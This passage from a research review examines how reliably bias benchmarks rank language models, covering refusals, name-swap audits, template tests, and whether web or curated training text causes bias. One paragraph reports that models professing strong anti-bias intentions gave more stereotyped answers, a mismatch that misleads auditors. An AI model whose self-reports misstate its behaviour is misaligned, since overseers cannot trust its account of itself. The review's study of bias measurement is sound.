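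A test this unreliable can still detect bias, even if it can't rank models with similar scores. Suppose two models score 0.55 and 0.60, and each score could easily be off by 0.1. Both models are clearly biased because their scores are far from zero, but the scores are too close together to tell which model is more biased.

### Which model is the most biased?

How models rank on bias depends on the test. Mistral Large had the largest bias of the ten models on Marked Personas, WinoBias, BiasLab and Reference Letters, but it scored 0.00 on Hiring, the smallest bias of any model that answered. GPT-5.2 had by far the smallest bias on Marked Personas but the third largest on Hiring.

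Kendall's W measures how well a whole set of rankings agree. The researcher ranks the models on each test and adds up each model's ranks. If every test produces the same order, the totals are as spread out as they can be. If the rankings cancel out, the totals are all equal. W is the actual spread divided by the largest possible one:

W = 12 × S / (m² × (n³ − n))

Here m is the number of tests, n is the number of models, and S is the sum of the squared differences between each model's rank total and the average rank total. If two tests both rank three models 1, 2, 3, the rank totals are 2, 4 and 6, so S is 8 and W is 1. If one test reverses the order, every rank total is 4 and W is 0.

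Guey and colleagues got a W of 0.07 from eight tests and nine models. They left out BBQ and BiasAsker, on which nearly every model scored zero, and Claude, which wouldn't answer the Hiring items. With eight tests, random rankings give an average W of about 0.12, because some models get higher totals by luck. When the researchers shuffled the rankings 20,000 times, 83% of the shuffles gave a W at least as high as the real one (p = 0.83), and only 5% gave a W above 0.23. The result rules out strong agreement between the tests but not weak agreement, because it covers only nine models.

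BiasLab is the team's own test, so they also calculated W without it and got 0.08. Other ways of scoring and selecting the tests didn't produce significant agreement either.

They then repeated eight of the ten tests for social class and age, with 124 items for each. The class rankings agreed no better than chance (W = 0.10, p = 0.82). The age rankings agreed somewhat (W = 0.32, p = 0.012), but only seven models had usable scores on every test. Dropping the two tests that had failed to separate the models on gender raised p to 0.054, and dropping the two that were nearly flat on age raised it to 0.14. The age result could be weak but real agreement, or it could be chance.

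The failure on gender likely occurred either because the models are too similar to rank or because the tests measure different things. To find out which, Guey and colleagues added six older or smaller models, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 8B. If similarity were the whole problem, a more varied group should have fixed it.

The tests became more reliable. Reliability rose from 0.39 to 0.71 for Marked Personas, from 0.11 to 0.22 for BiasLab and from 0.04 to 0.13 for OpinionQA. But the rankings still didn't agree, with a W of 0.13 for all sixteen models and 0.11 for the six weaker ones. The weaker models scored as more biased overall on only two of the six tests in this comparison. The researchers conclude that the tests probably measure different things.

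That may be right, but the experiment is weaker evidence than it looks. Random error limits the correlation between two tests to roughly the square root of the product of their reliabilities. For BiasLab and OpinionQA, that limit is about 0.17 even with the weaker models included, so the two tests could rank the models quite differently even if they measured exactly the same bias. Hiring and WinoBias, the two most reliable tests, would have been more informative, but the team didn't run them on the weaker models.

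More items would reduce the random error. To raise a test's reliability from r to some target, its length has to grow by this factor:

factor = target × (1 − r) / (r × (1 − target))

Guey and colleagues estimate that to reach a reliability of 0.8, Hiring would need about 38 items instead of 12, Marked Personas about 248 instead of 40, and BiasLab about 1,000 instead of 32. These figures are rough because they depend on uncertain reliability estimates. Longer tests would make each ranking repeatable, but two perfectly repeatable tests can still rank the models differently.

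The team rebuilt all ten tests from their published descriptions and hasn't yet checked its versions against the original results. For Reference Letters and BOLD, the originals used trained classifiers, but the team counted words from a list. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from how the team rebuilt the tests. All the items were in English, and none were about race.

### Opposite directions

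The signs of the averages in the table are better evidence that the tests measure different things. Marked Personas, WinoBias and OpinionQA gave positive averages, while Hiring and BiasLab gave negative ones. When models had to choose between equally good male and female candidates, they mostly chose the woman. They also picked candidates from working-class backgrounds over those from elite backgrounds in 273 of 278 decisions.

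Guey and colleagues attribute this to the format, arguing that models follow stereotypes when they write freely and overcorrect when they have to choose. The OpinionQA results fit this explanation poorly, because that test also requires the model to choose an answer.

*To Compare, or Not to Compare* gives another reason to doubt that format is the explanation. In its tests, ten other models had to choose between two options with no neutral answer. On BBQ questions, which require guessing something about a person, the models tended to choose the stereotypical answer. When the question was who should get something desirable, they favoured women. Both tests used forced choices, so the difference probably has more to do with the type of question. A model may have learned to be careful either when guessing who did something or when deciding who deserves something, but not both.

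The common scale also gives the same sign to favouring men and to matching a stereotype. A model can write about female nurses and male mechanics and also prefer a woman to an equally qualified man for a job. These two results are compatible, but they would have opposite signs on the scale.

In *Position*, Morehouse, Swaroop and Pan (2025) point out that the field has no system for reconciling conflicting bias tests. Until it has one, anyone who says one model is less biased than another should name the test. This also applies to Huang and colleagues' comparison, which ranks GPT-2 against their own models by the sentiment of short continuations.

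### Neutral answers and refusals

A test is saturated when almost every model gets the same score at one end of the scale. In Guey and colleagues' study, BBQ and BiasAsker were saturated for gender. Current models nearly always correctly answer "unknown" to BBQ's unanswerable questions. On BiasAsker, the typical model called the two groups equal 98% of the time. Gemini 3 Flash did so only 45% of the time, which is why it produced nearly all the variation on that test.

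Whether a test is saturated depends on which models it compares. Differences between models accounted for 0.5% of the variation in BBQ scores among the ten current models. Adding weaker models raised this to 10.8%, because they still get some of the questions wrong.

A near-perfect BBQ score shows that a model can recognise a question it has no basis for answering, but not that it is free of stereotypes. When *To Compare, or Not to Compare* removed the neutral option, ten models' preference for the stereotypical answer on gender questions ranged from 0.06 to 0.34, on a scale where 0 is no preference and 1 is always choosing the stereotype. A model with a score of 0.34 chose the stereotypical answer about two thirds of the time. Even when a neutral option was available, the answers that named a group were skewed.

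The drawback of removing the neutral option is that it forces the model to guess when the neutral answer would be more sensible. Both versions of the test are still useful, because the forced version shows which way the model leans when it has to guess, and the ordinary version shows how often it guesses.

Refusals cause a similar problem. Claude Sonnet 4 refused every gender item in the Hiring test, responding that names alone were not enough to decide. That is arguably the right response, but it produced no score, so the researchers had to drop Claude from the ranking. Neither Claude nor GPT-5.2 gave any usable answers on the age version, though Claude refused only 8% of the time on the class version.

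Counting a refusal as a neutral answer can hide a large bias. Suppose a model declines 90 of 100 hiring questions and picks the man in 8 of the remaining 10. If refusals count as neutral, the gap between men and women is 6 percentage points. Among the questions it answered, the gap is 60 points. Guey and colleagues recommend reporting "declined" as a separate outcome next to the bias score, which avoids choosing between these figures.

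A test can also penalise cautious answers. *Are Bias Evaluation Methods Biased?* (Berrayana, Rooney and colleagues, 2025) compared five models on three tests of nationality bias. The first used BBQ and scored models by the share of questions they answered correctly. In the second, a language model rated answers to loaded questions, such as why people from some country "always act so entitled". The third followed Huang and colleagues' sentiment method, with ten templates of its own.

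Llama 3.1 8B came last on BBQ, second with the language-model judge and third on sentiment. It came last on BBQ partly because it was cautious. One BBQ item describes a British friend who was rude to guests at an event, and asks who is a rude guest. Llama answered "Not answerable", which BBQ counts as wrong because the expected answer is the British friend, though one could argue that being rude once doesn't make someone a rude person.

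The disagreement in this study isn't surprising. It compared only five models, and one of them, Llama 3.1 70B, was also the judge. The sentiment test used only 300 prompts, and Berrayana and colleagues scored each model by its largest distance between any two nationalities, whereas Huang and colleagues averaged over all pairs. With many nationalities and few texts for each, the largest distance will often be mostly noise. The study shows that these three procedures can rank models differently, but it doesn't show how much of the difference would remain in a larger test.

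### From short prompts to bedtime stories

Even if two short tests agreed, a model's longer writing might be different. *Bias in Language Models* compared its short test, which asks for the next word after a phrase like "accountant is", with three tasks that people might really give a model:

- writing a bedtime story about a child who grows up to have a certain job
- inventing a typical user of a product, as designers do when they plan one
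- writing a short paragraph about a worker for someone learning English

The researchers used the same 40 occupations throughout, half held mostly by women and half mostly by men. For each task and occupation, they generated 30 texts from most models and 64 from the others, and counted a text as male if more than half of its gendered pronouns were male.

Each test has three scores. Neutrality is the average absolute gap between the male and female shares. Skew is the average signed gap, and a positive skew means more men. The stereotype score is the share of results that match the job's majority gender minus the share that go against it.

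They could run the short test on seven models: three sizes of Llama-2 and four of Google's Flan-PaLM. The table shows how well the short test's ranking matched each task's ranking, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse.

| Task | Neutrality | Skew | Stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedtime stories | −0.07 | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| Product users | −0.25 | 0.54 | −0.36 |
| English exercises | 0.18 | −0.39 | 0.54 |

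The nine correlations average 0.12, and none is statistically significant. With only seven models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.79 to be significant, so the study would probably have missed a moderate relationship. Still, most of the correlations would be high if the short test were a good substitute for the tasks, but four of them are negative.

The researchers also checked whether the short test could identify the least biased model. Among the three sizes of Llama-2, the middle one came out as least biased on all three of the test's scores. The tasks agreed in three cases out of nine, as expected from random guessing. The rule for skew is odd, though, because it treats the lowest score as the least biased even if it is negative, so a model that wrote almost entirely about women would rank best.

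The realistic tasks didn't predict each other either. Across nine models, now including GPT-4 and Mixtral-8x7B, the average correlations between pairs of tasks were 0.04, 0.06 and 0.18. A model that writes balanced bedtime stories may still invent mostly male product users. Making a test more realistic therefore makes it more useful to people who do that task, but doesn't make it a general measure of bias. The researchers say that teachers should test the exact exercises they plan to use.

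A model's description of its own tendencies can also be a poor guide to its behaviour. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) found that general personality questionnaires predicted behaviour on specific tasks poorly, and that questions about the specific behaviour could do much better. It also found that models which expressed strong intentions to avoid bias gave more stereotyped answers on an implicit test, so relying on their self-reports would have misled an auditor.

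### Names on job, loan and hospital files

Researchers can also test the words they want to compare in a realistic decision. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, did this for hiring, lending and emergency medicine. They wrote 12 fictional files for each setting and used the same 40 names on every file, five for each combination of gender and racial or ethnic group (White, Black, Hispanic and Asian). A difference between groups therefore couldn't come from differences in the files.

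An earlier study of charity applications found that models favoured minority applicants when rating them one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking applicants side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether this also happens in other settings. They had five models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, rate files from 1 to 5, make yes-or-no decisions about them, and rank them in sets of four.

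The researchers planned 36 comparisons before collecting the data. These covered Black, Hispanic and Asian names against White names, and women's names against men's, in each setting and format. With 36 comparisons, about two would look significant at the usual 5% level by luck, so the researchers corrected for this. None of the 36 differences was significant after the correction. The closest result to a bias in hiring was a slightly higher rating for Black applicants, by 0.047 points, with a 95% interval from 0.002 to 0.092 before the correction.

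Switching from rating to ranking had no detectable effect either. For Black applicants in hiring, the difference between the two formats was 0.01 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.15 to 0.17. Position in the list did have an effect that rivalled that of the names. The candidate listed first gained 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest effect of a name group, though the difference between those two figures could be due to chance. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, incorrectly cite the study as showing that rating versus ranking had effects rivalling those of race and gender.

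A null result is only useful if the test could have detected an effect, so the researchers added artificial gaps to the hospital rankings and tried to recover them. They measured a gap of 0.50 as 0.48 and one of 0.25 as 0.19, but couldn't reliably distinguish gaps of 0.10 or less from zero. With more hiring data, they could rule out a ranking penalty for Black applicants as large as the 0.067 positions the charity study found for Asian applicants. They couldn't rule out a penalty of that size in lending or medicine. The study is therefore good evidence against large name effects in these tasks, but weaker evidence against small ones.

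Counterfactual pairs don't work well when a model sees both versions together. When four files were identical apart from the names, the models ranked all four equally every time. They did the same when the files differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so the ties aren't evidence that the models handle race with special care. In most of these cases, the models described the request as a test of bias when the researchers asked what it had been for.

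Vohra and Ravikiran therefore mixed files of different quality so that no single prompt looked like a bias test. When asked an open question, the models called only 2% of these prompts bias tests. But when a multiple-choice question included "a test of fairness" as an option, they chose it for 70% of the prompts. They also chose it for 74% of prompts with no racial contrast, so the wording of the question probably suggested the answer.

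The models in this study didn't measurably favour women, whereas most of those in Guey and colleagues' Hiring test clearly did. The two studies used different models, but their tasks also differed. In the Hiring test, the model had to pick one of two equal candidates, so it had little besides gender on which to base its choice. Vohra and Ravikiran supplied complete files and allowed ties. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* similarly found no significant difference between its forced comparisons and its one-at-a-time questions once the prompt contained enough information to answer. A strong preference in a forced choice with little information may therefore have little effect on decisions that involve more evidence.

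Young and Matthews found a similar pattern for pain treatment. They tested 17 models in 24 configurations on 56 medical cases, changing the patient's race and sex. None of the 1,386 comparisons in the larger of their two studies was statistically significant after correction. The choice of model and settings made a much bigger difference. The same patients, presented as white men, received the high opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses, depending on the configuration. The evidence is less precise for opioids than for pain ratings, and the smaller study couldn't rule out gaps of about 20 percentage points between groups.

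### What template tests are good for

Given these results, it might seem sensible to stop using short templates. But they have advantages that realistic tests tend to lose.

The main advantage of templates is control, which is easy to lose in a complicated study. When every word goes into every template, it is hard to give one group weaker material by mistake. Vohra and Ravikiran made this mistake in a check that used reworded instructions, where Black applicants' ratings appeared to fall 0.32 points below White applicants'. They had assigned the Black names to weaker applications, which averaged 2.96 under the original instructions, compared with 3.39 for the applications with White names. When they compared the groups on the same applications, the gap shrank to 0.01.

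Templates also take few resources to run, and anyone can repeat the test exactly. *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025) proposes a more realistic alternative but still describes template tests as easy to use and useful for finding specific kinds of bias. *Bias in Language Models* also defends standard tests, because a more complex prompt may partly measure how well a model understands the task. This matters a lot for base models such as GPT-2, which don't reliably follow instructions.

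Templates can give stable scores if they are varied enough. *CALM* (Gupta, Venkit and colleagues, 2023) combines 224 templates, built from 16 existing datasets, with 350 names to make 78,400 prompts. Its score measures how much a model's accuracy on ordinary language tasks varies between groups of names. Swapping in synonyms and adding clauses or adjectives changed the scores of five models by less than 10% and did not change their ranking. The paper contrasts this with an older test, whose score dropped from 41.6 to 13.4 after similar changes.

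CALM also measured how similar the templates in each of eight datasets are to one another. Huang and colleagues' set has only ten templates, but they were the second most varied, after CALM's own.

A stable score can still be wrong. For each template, Gupta and colleagues take the gap between the groups with the highest and lowest accuracy, then average these gaps. Part of that average is noise, which adds about the same amount each time the score is computed over 224 templates. When they averaged each group's accuracy over all the templates, the groups were within 3 percentage points of each other. Much of the score must therefore come from gaps that favor different groups in different templates.

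A template test is best for finding out whether a particular bias is present in a particular kind of sentence, and in which direction. It can also show whether a change to a model made that bias larger or smaller, provided the prompts stay the same and the model still responds to the slot. It can't support a general ranking of models without evidence that other tests produce a similar order.

### What to report beside the score

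- **The claim, in one sentence.** "With these ten templates, the model wrote more positively about bakers than accountants" is a claim that the test can support. "The model is biased against accountants" needs more evidence.
- **The direction as well as the size.**
- **The reliability.** Split the templates into two halves, score all the models on each, and publish the correlation. If it is low, don't rank the models.
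- **The noise floor** from rerunning the same prompts. Young and Matthews also recommend comparing each pair with the same random seed, so that both versions start from the same random numbers.
- **The smallest bias that the test could have detected,** especially if it found none. Planting an artificial difference in the data is a good way to check.
- **The shares of refusals and neutral answers,** next to the score for the remaining answers.
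- **The result of a second test in a different format,** even if it disagrees.
- **The exact configuration,** including the model version, sampling settings and any hidden instructions. If the score is meant to say something about a product, test the product on the task its users will give it.

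## Comparing GPT-2 with models trained on news and Wikipedia

In a short appendix, Huang and colleagues compare GPT-2 with their own news and Wikipedia models, before any debiasing of those models. They ran the largest version of GPT-2 on the same country, occupation and name prompts and computed I.F. and G.F., the two averages of Wasserstein distances. GPT-2 had the worse score in most cases. They wrote that this is "potentially related to the use of training data from the web" but didn't test the idea. The paper shows the scores as bar charts without printing the values, so it is easier to see which model scored worse than by how much.

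Three slots, two scores and two other models give 12 comparisons with GPT-2 for each sentiment classifier. These comparisons are not independent, because I.F. and G.F. are calculated from the same texts and every comparison involves the same GPT-2. Counting three results, one for each slot, would be fairer.

The paper's main finding about bias is that the news model and the Wikipedia model both showed what Huang and colleagues call considerable levels of it. The gaps that people's ratings confirmed, between designers and accountants and between Libya and Iceland, came from the news model, which was trained on text that professional journalists had written and edited. Training on curated text therefore doesn't make a model neutral. At most, the comparison shows that GPT-2 is more biased than two other biased models.

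These results are for base models, and nearly all the evidence dates from 2019 to 2021. We can't infer from them how a current assistant would score, because its developers will have used different web text and a lot of post-training.

### GPT-2 and Google's news model

Sheng and colleagues got a similar result in 2019 with different prompts and a different measure. They compared the small version of GPT-2 with LM_1B, a Google language model trained on news. Each model generated 1,000 texts for each of six groups, half from prompts about respect and half from prompts about occupations. With both kinds of prompt, GPT-2's texts were more negative about Black people than white people, and about gay people than straight people. LM_1B was less biased overall, a result the paper reports in charts and one sentence.

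The agreement between the two studies is useful because their weaknesses differ. The prompts about respect and occupations, such as "The woman worked as", force the next words to describe the person, so drift is less of a problem than with some of Huang's templates. GPT-2 was also the largest model in Huang's comparison, whereas the other study used the small GPT-2, which has little more than 100 million parameters, compared with about a billion for LM_1B. If bigger models were simply more biased, LM_1B should have looked worse than GPT-2.

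However, LM_1B has an older design. It builds a representation of each word from its letters and passes the result to an LSTM, a network that carries a running summary of the text forward. GPT-2 is a transformer, which can use every earlier word directly. An LSTM might lose information about the group in the prompt sooner than a transformer, which would make its texts about different groups more alike.

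Both studies also use GPT-2 as their only web-trained model. They are fairly good evidence that GPT-2 shows more bias than three particular models trained on edited text. But GPT-2 was trained on one collection of web pages, WebText, and a model trained on another collection might have given a different result.

### Differences besides the source of the text

The three models in Huang's comparison differ in several ways:

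| | GPT-2 | News model | Wikipedia model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 1.5 billion | 708 million | 257 million |
| Design | Transformer | Transformer-XL, 48 layers | Transformer-XL, 18 layers |
| Training text | 40 GB of web pages | 40 GB of news | Just over 100 million tokens |

Transformer-XL is a transformer variant that keeps its internal results from the previous stretch of text, so it can use a longer context.

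The news model is the better comparison because it had about as much training text as GPT-2, but it is half GPT-2's size. OpenAI also released a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters, and testing it would have removed most of the difference in size.

The Wikipedia model differs from GPT-2 in nearly every respect. Its training settings also imply that it was trained on the same articles many times. If a batch of 512 means 512 sequences of 512 tokens each, then 250,000 training steps come to about 66 billion tokens, or more than 600 passes through WikiText-103. The news model also processed about 66 billion tokens, but from a much larger collection, so it probably went through each article fewer than ten times. Hundreds of repetitions may make a model imitate its training articles unusually closely, so the Wikipedia model's bias score could reflect the repetition as well as the quality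 of the articles.

At least Huang and colleagues describe one set of sampling settings for all their experiments. Scores for GPT-2 and a news model taken from separate papers would not share the same settings, and changes in the test setup can change the measured bias of a single model. Akyürek and colleagues found that GPT-2's texts about women were 1.07 times as toxic as its texts about men when they were 10 tokens long, and 1.43 times as toxic at 50 tokens. With a different set of prompts, the ratios were 1.27 and 1.23. When the temperature was lowered from 1.0 to 0.6 in the 10-token test, the texts about men became the more toxic ones.

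### Texts that leave the subject

The news and Wikipedia models often wrote about something other than the word in the slot. This table shows how often their texts repeated the word, and how often they passed the automatic check of similarity to the prompt:

| Slot | News: repeats the word | Wikipedia: repeats the word | News: similar to prompt | Wikipedia: similar to prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
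| Occupation | 9.9% | 24.3% | 17.9% | 40.3% |
| Country | 23.0% | 31.1% | 33.9% | 49.5% |
| Name | 28.0% | 53.5% | 14.3% | 33.1% |

A simple model shows how much this can matter. Suppose a share r of the texts stay on the subject, and the distance between bakers and accountants among those texts is d. Suppose also that the remaining texts have the same scores whichever occupation is in the prompt. At every sentiment threshold, the gap between the two prompts is then r times the gap among the texts that stay on the subject. Since the Wasserstein-1 distance is the average of these gaps:

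measured distance = r × d

Suppose three models write about bakers and accountants with the same bias, so that d is 0.2 for each, but they stay on the subject 18%, 40% and 80% of the time. Their distances would be 0.036, 0.08 and 0.16.

The real numbers won't be this neat, because a text can be relevant without repeating the word, and the similarity check misses some relevant texts. But the effect could easily be large enough to change the ranking of the models. Huang and colleagues don't give relevance figures for GPT-2. If its texts were relevant twice as often as the news model's, that alone could double its score.

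The higher score would still reflect a bigger difference in tone that users of GPT-2 would see between the two occupations, but it wouldn't show that training on web text had given GPT-2 stronger prejudices about them. GPT-2 is public, so anyone can generate texts with it and measure how many stay on the subject. Anyone who repeats the comparison should check this first.

### Countries chosen from a rival's extremes

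The choice of countries also makes the comparison unfair, but in GPT-2's favour. Huang and colleagues picked the ten countries with the most extreme results in their own baseline model, which should exaggerate the baseline's score more than GPT-2's.

Suppose GPT-2 and the baseline are equally biased across all countries, but their average scores for each country have a correlation of 0.7. If we choose two countries that the baseline scores 0.30 apart, we should expect GPT-2 to score them only 0.7 × 0.30 = 0.21 apart. GPT-2 would look 30% less biased than the baseline just because we used the baseline to pick the countries.

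The selection could therefore only have hidden part of the difference, and it doesn't affect the results for occupations or names.

The advantage to GPT-2 is probably small, though. Sentiment scores for Gopher, which was trained on another collection of text, split the same ten countries into two clusters, with all the Middle Eastern countries in the lower one. If a country's score depended mostly on the quirks of one model, the pattern wouldn't have carried over so well.

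### Does size explain the difference?

*Scaling Language Models* provides the most relevant evidence on size, because its six models, from 44 million to 280 billion parameters, were all trained on the same text. The team tested them with Huang's countries and occupations and reported G.F. at each size. They found no clear trend with size, particularly for countries and occupations. The three models in the GPT-2 comparison fall well within this range of sizes, so size is unlikely to be the main reason for GPT-2's worse scores on those two slots.

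The evidence has gaps because the team didn't test names or report I.F. Any two of the six models could also differ despite the lack of a clear trend, so a modest effect between 708 million and 1.5 billion parameters could have gone unnoticed.

Other tests do find that model size affects bias. *StereoSet* (2020) measures how often a model prefers a stereotypical phrase to one that contradicts the stereotype, where 50% means no preference. GPT-2's score rose from 56.4% for the small model to 58.2% for the medium and 60.1% for the large, although OpenAI had trained all three on WebText. Models that were better at telling meaningful phrases from meaningless ones also tended to prefer stereotypes more often. A stronger model learns more of the patterns in its training text, including stereotypes.

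*Fewer Errors, but More Stereotypes?* (2022) found that larger models had higher gender-bias scores on prompts about occupations but made fewer gender errors on Winogender, which tests whether a model can tell whom a pronoun refers to. On the same test, the smallest Gopher model got 53.3% correct and the largest got 71.4%. So whether larger models look more or less biased depends on whether the test has right answers.

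*To Compare, or Not to Compare* provides much newer evidence that the prompt format matters too. Across 12 models of different sizes, the researchers correlated the number of parameters with the strength of each model's preference between groups. They used five tests for each of three categories (gender, race and religion), which gave 15 correlations per format. When the prompt made the model choose between two options, nine of the 15 were significant, and larger models had stronger preferences. When each prompt contained only one option, one correlation was significant.

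Huang's prompts name one country or occupation at a time, so they are closer to the second format, and the result fits Gopher's. But these were recent models answering questions after step-by-step reasoning, so the match isn't close. Running all four sizes of GPT-2 on Huang's prompts would be a more direct test. If the 774-million-parameter version still scored worse than the news model, size would no longer be a plausible explanation.

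### Flat and emotional writing

Wikipedia's editors are expected to write in a neutral tone, and most news reports are fairly restrained, while the web includes reviews, rants and fan pages. This difference in tone affects the bias score even if the sources treat the groups alike in every other way.

Suppose a model's text about bakers scores 0.7 on average and its text about accountants scores 0.5. If the model wrote more flatly, so that every score was half as far from 0.5, the averages would be 0.6 and 0.5. The Wasserstein-1 distance between the two occupations' scores would also halve. The model would still favour bakers over accountants in the same way, but in milder words.

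Dhamala and colleagues compared several published models and found this kind of difference in style. One of them, CTRL, imitates a different source depending on a code at the start of the prompt. The researchers used its codes for Wikipedia and for two Reddit forums, one for opinions and one for idle thoughts. CTRL wrote more texts with positive sentiment and more with negative sentiment when given the Reddit codes than when given the Wikipedia code. The researchers also tested GPT-2 and a version of BERT trained on Wikipedia and books. The table shows the share of texts with negative regard, meaning they made the person look bad. The first row is for sentences people wrote for Wikipedia.

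| Source of the texts | Men | Women | African Americans | European Americans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia itself | 7.4% | 5.8% | 13.8% | 12.5% |
| BERT | 3.5% | 2.8% | 8.1% | 7.9% |
| GPT-2 | 27.9% | 33.0% | 30.6% | 30.3% |
| CTRL, Wikipedia | 7.3% | 5.4% | 25.0% | 25.1% |
| CTRL, opinions | 10.8% | 8.5% | 34.1% | 33.2% |
| CTRL, thoughts | 8.8% | 6.7% | 32.0% | 31.8% |

GPT-2 wrote negatively about African Americans almost four times as often as BERT did. But it was nearly as negative about European Americans, so the gap between the groups was only 0.3 percentage points, compared with 0.2 for BERT. The largest racial gap in the table, 1.3 points, is in sentences from Wikipedia itself. Gaps this small could easily be due to chance, so they don't show that GPT-2 was more racially biased than BERT.

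For gender, though, GPT-2's gap was 5.1 points, with women portrayed worse. No other row has a gap of more than 2.3 points, and in all of those rows men are portrayed worse. GPT-2's gender gap is harder to attribute to style, because switching CTRL from Wikipedia to opinions raised its negative regard for both men and women but widened the gap between them by only 0.4 points.

Dhamala and colleagues conclude that GPT-2 and the two Reddit styles of CTRL conform more to social biases than BERT and CTRL's Wikipedia style. The table supports this for gender bias in GPT-2. For race, it mostly shows that some models write more negatively about everyone. BERT is also an awkward choice for this comparison because Google designed it to fill in missing words rather than to write.

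### When web text gets the credit

*StereoSet* makes the opposite guess about GPT-2's training data. It combines two scores. The language score is the percentage of cases in which a model prefers a meaningful phrase to a meaningless one, and the stereotype score is the percentage described above. The combined score is:

combined = language score × min(stereotype score, 100 − stereotype score) / 50

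A model that always prefers meaningful phrases and has no lean towards stereotypes gets 100. One that always chooses the stereotype gets 0.

| Model | Training text | Language | Stereotype | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 40 GB, web | 83.6 | 56.4 | 73.0 |
| GPT-2 large | 40 GB, web | 88.3 | 60.1 | 70.5 |
| BERT base | 16 GB, Wikipedia and books | 85.4 | 58.3 | 71.2 |
| BERT large | 16 GB, Wikipedia and books | 85.8 | 59.3 | 69.9 |
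| RoBERTa base | 160 GB, mostly web | 68.2 | 50.5 | 67.5 |
| RoBERTa large | 160 GB, mostly web | 75.8 | 54.8 | 68.5 |

GPT-2 small had the best combined score of any single model in *StereoSet*. *StereoSet* conjectures that its training data helped, because moderated Reddit forums, such as one on feminism, might have exposed it to both stereotypes and their opposites. This explanation is weak, because WebText contains the pages that Reddit users linked to, not their discussions. But it has about as much support as the suggestion that web data made GPT-2 worse. In both cases, researchers saw how a finished model had scored and looked for a reason in its training text. *StereoSet* acknowledges that the models differ in design as well as training text.

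The stereotype scores alone show no consistent difference between models trained on web text and those trained on curated text. GPT-2 small scores lower than both BERT models, while GPT-2 large scores higher. RoBERTa, a later model with much the same design as BERT, has the lowest scores of all despite being trained on web text. That may just be because it did badly on the language part of the test, since a model that chose at random would get a perfect stereotype score of 50.

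Different collections of web text can also produce very different models. *Scaling Language Models* compares GPT-2 with two DeepMind models of nearly the same size (1.4 billion parameters), one trained on C4, a cleaned version of Common Crawl, and the other on Gopher's own mixture of web pages, books, news and code. The estimated chance that at least one of 25 unprompted texts would be toxic was 42% for GPT-2, 19% for the model trained on Gopher's mixture and 12% for the model trained on C4. The most and least toxic models were both trained on web text. Toxicity isn't the same as bias, because a model can be equally toxic about every group, but the result is a good reason not to treat GPT-2 as typical of web-trained models.

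Researchers still draw general conclusions from comparisons like these. *Dutch CrowS-Pairs* (2025) tested models with Dutch sentences and concluded that those related to RoBERTa, which were trained on large internet collections, were especially prone to bias. Smaller, more carefully curated or multilingual models generally showed less bias, but any of those three differences could be responsible. In *StereoSet*, which used English, RoBERTa was the least stereotyped model. The two papers differ in language, test and exact models, so they don't strictly contradict each other, but a general rule that internet text makes models more biased should hold in both.

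## Testing whether the training text causes the bias

A base model starts with random parameters, so it must have learned what it writes about nurses or Syrians from its training text. It is harder to find out whether web text causes more bias than edited text would. The comparison of GPT-2 with the news and Wikipedia models can't settle this because the models also differ in size and design. A better experiment is to train the same model several times, changing only the text.

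### One model, three training sets

Ali and colleagues tested this with BERT, the Google model that fills in hidden words. They used four sizes, with 11, 29, 42 and 110 million parameters, and trained a separate model of each size on each of three datasets: English pages from Common Crawl, English Wikipedia, and both together, alternating between the two at every step. All 12 models trained for 8,000 steps. The researchers fixed the order of the data, so models of different sizes trained on the same text.

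They measured gender bias with the corrected pronoun score on 28 professions and ignored its sign. A score of zero means naming the profession doesn't shift the balance between "he" and "she". For other groups, their prompts each named one of about 50 identities, such as Muslim, elderly or gay people, and the model filled in the word after "is". A sentiment classifier trained on tweets rated the 20 most probable completions, and the score is their average negative sentiment.

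The paper shows the scores only as charts, but describes these patterns:

| Training text | Gender gap as the model gets bigger | Negative sentiment about identity groups |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | Falls | Highest, and rises with size |
| Both | No consistent trend | In between |
| Wikipedia | Rises slightly | Lowest |

So curated text lowered one bias and, at least in the larger models, seems to have raised another. Anyone choosing between these training sets would have to decide which bias matters more for the intended use. Huang and colleagues' comparison relied on sentiment, the measure on which Wikipedia did well here, so a test of pronouns might have ranked their models differently.

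The words the models filled in make the sentiment result more convincing. The Common Crawl models often described people as "stupid", "sick" or "insane", and one completion was "Muslim people are dangerous". The Wikipedia models' negative words tended to be ones like "wrong", "injured" and "wounded". A sentence about an injured person has negative sentiment but doesn't insult anybody, so a measure of regard might have shown an even bigger difference between the two training sets.

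However, the sentiment score measures how negative the models are about groups in general, not how differently they treat each group. Part of the result could therefore reflect the difference between blunt and restrained writing, which also complicates the GPT-2 comparison. This difference probably doesn't explain the whole result, because elderly, deaf and Muslim people stood out as targets of negative words across model sizes.

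The researchers also trained only one model for each combination of size and text. Repeating the training with different random starting values would have changed the scores by an unknown amount. This is a bigger worry for the gender trends, which are small, than for sentiment. The researchers saved the models every 900 steps. The Wikipedia models' negative sentiment stayed low throughout training, while all but the smallest Common Crawl model scored higher.

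Finally, the models were small and trained only briefly, and BERT, unlike GPT-2, doesn't continue a text from left to right. The experiment is good evidence that the choice of text can change a model's bias, but we can't infer from it how large the effect would be in GPT-2, let alone in a current model.

### Checking the two collections

If the text caused these differences, they should appear in the text too. Ali and colleagues compared how often each occupation appeared with male and female pronouns in the two collections. The table shows the four occupations with at least one significant difference, out of the ten the paper lists. Positive numbers mean the pairing is more typical of Common Crawl, and negative numbers mean it is more typical of Wikipedia. The researchers counted values above about 1.64 or below about -1.64 as significant.

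| Occupation | With "he", "him", "his" | With "she", "her", "hers" |
|---|---|---|
| Model | −1.00 | −1.64 |
| Nurse | −0.25 | 2.87 |
| Professor | −4.14 | 1.33 |
| Teacher | −3.37 | 2.47 |

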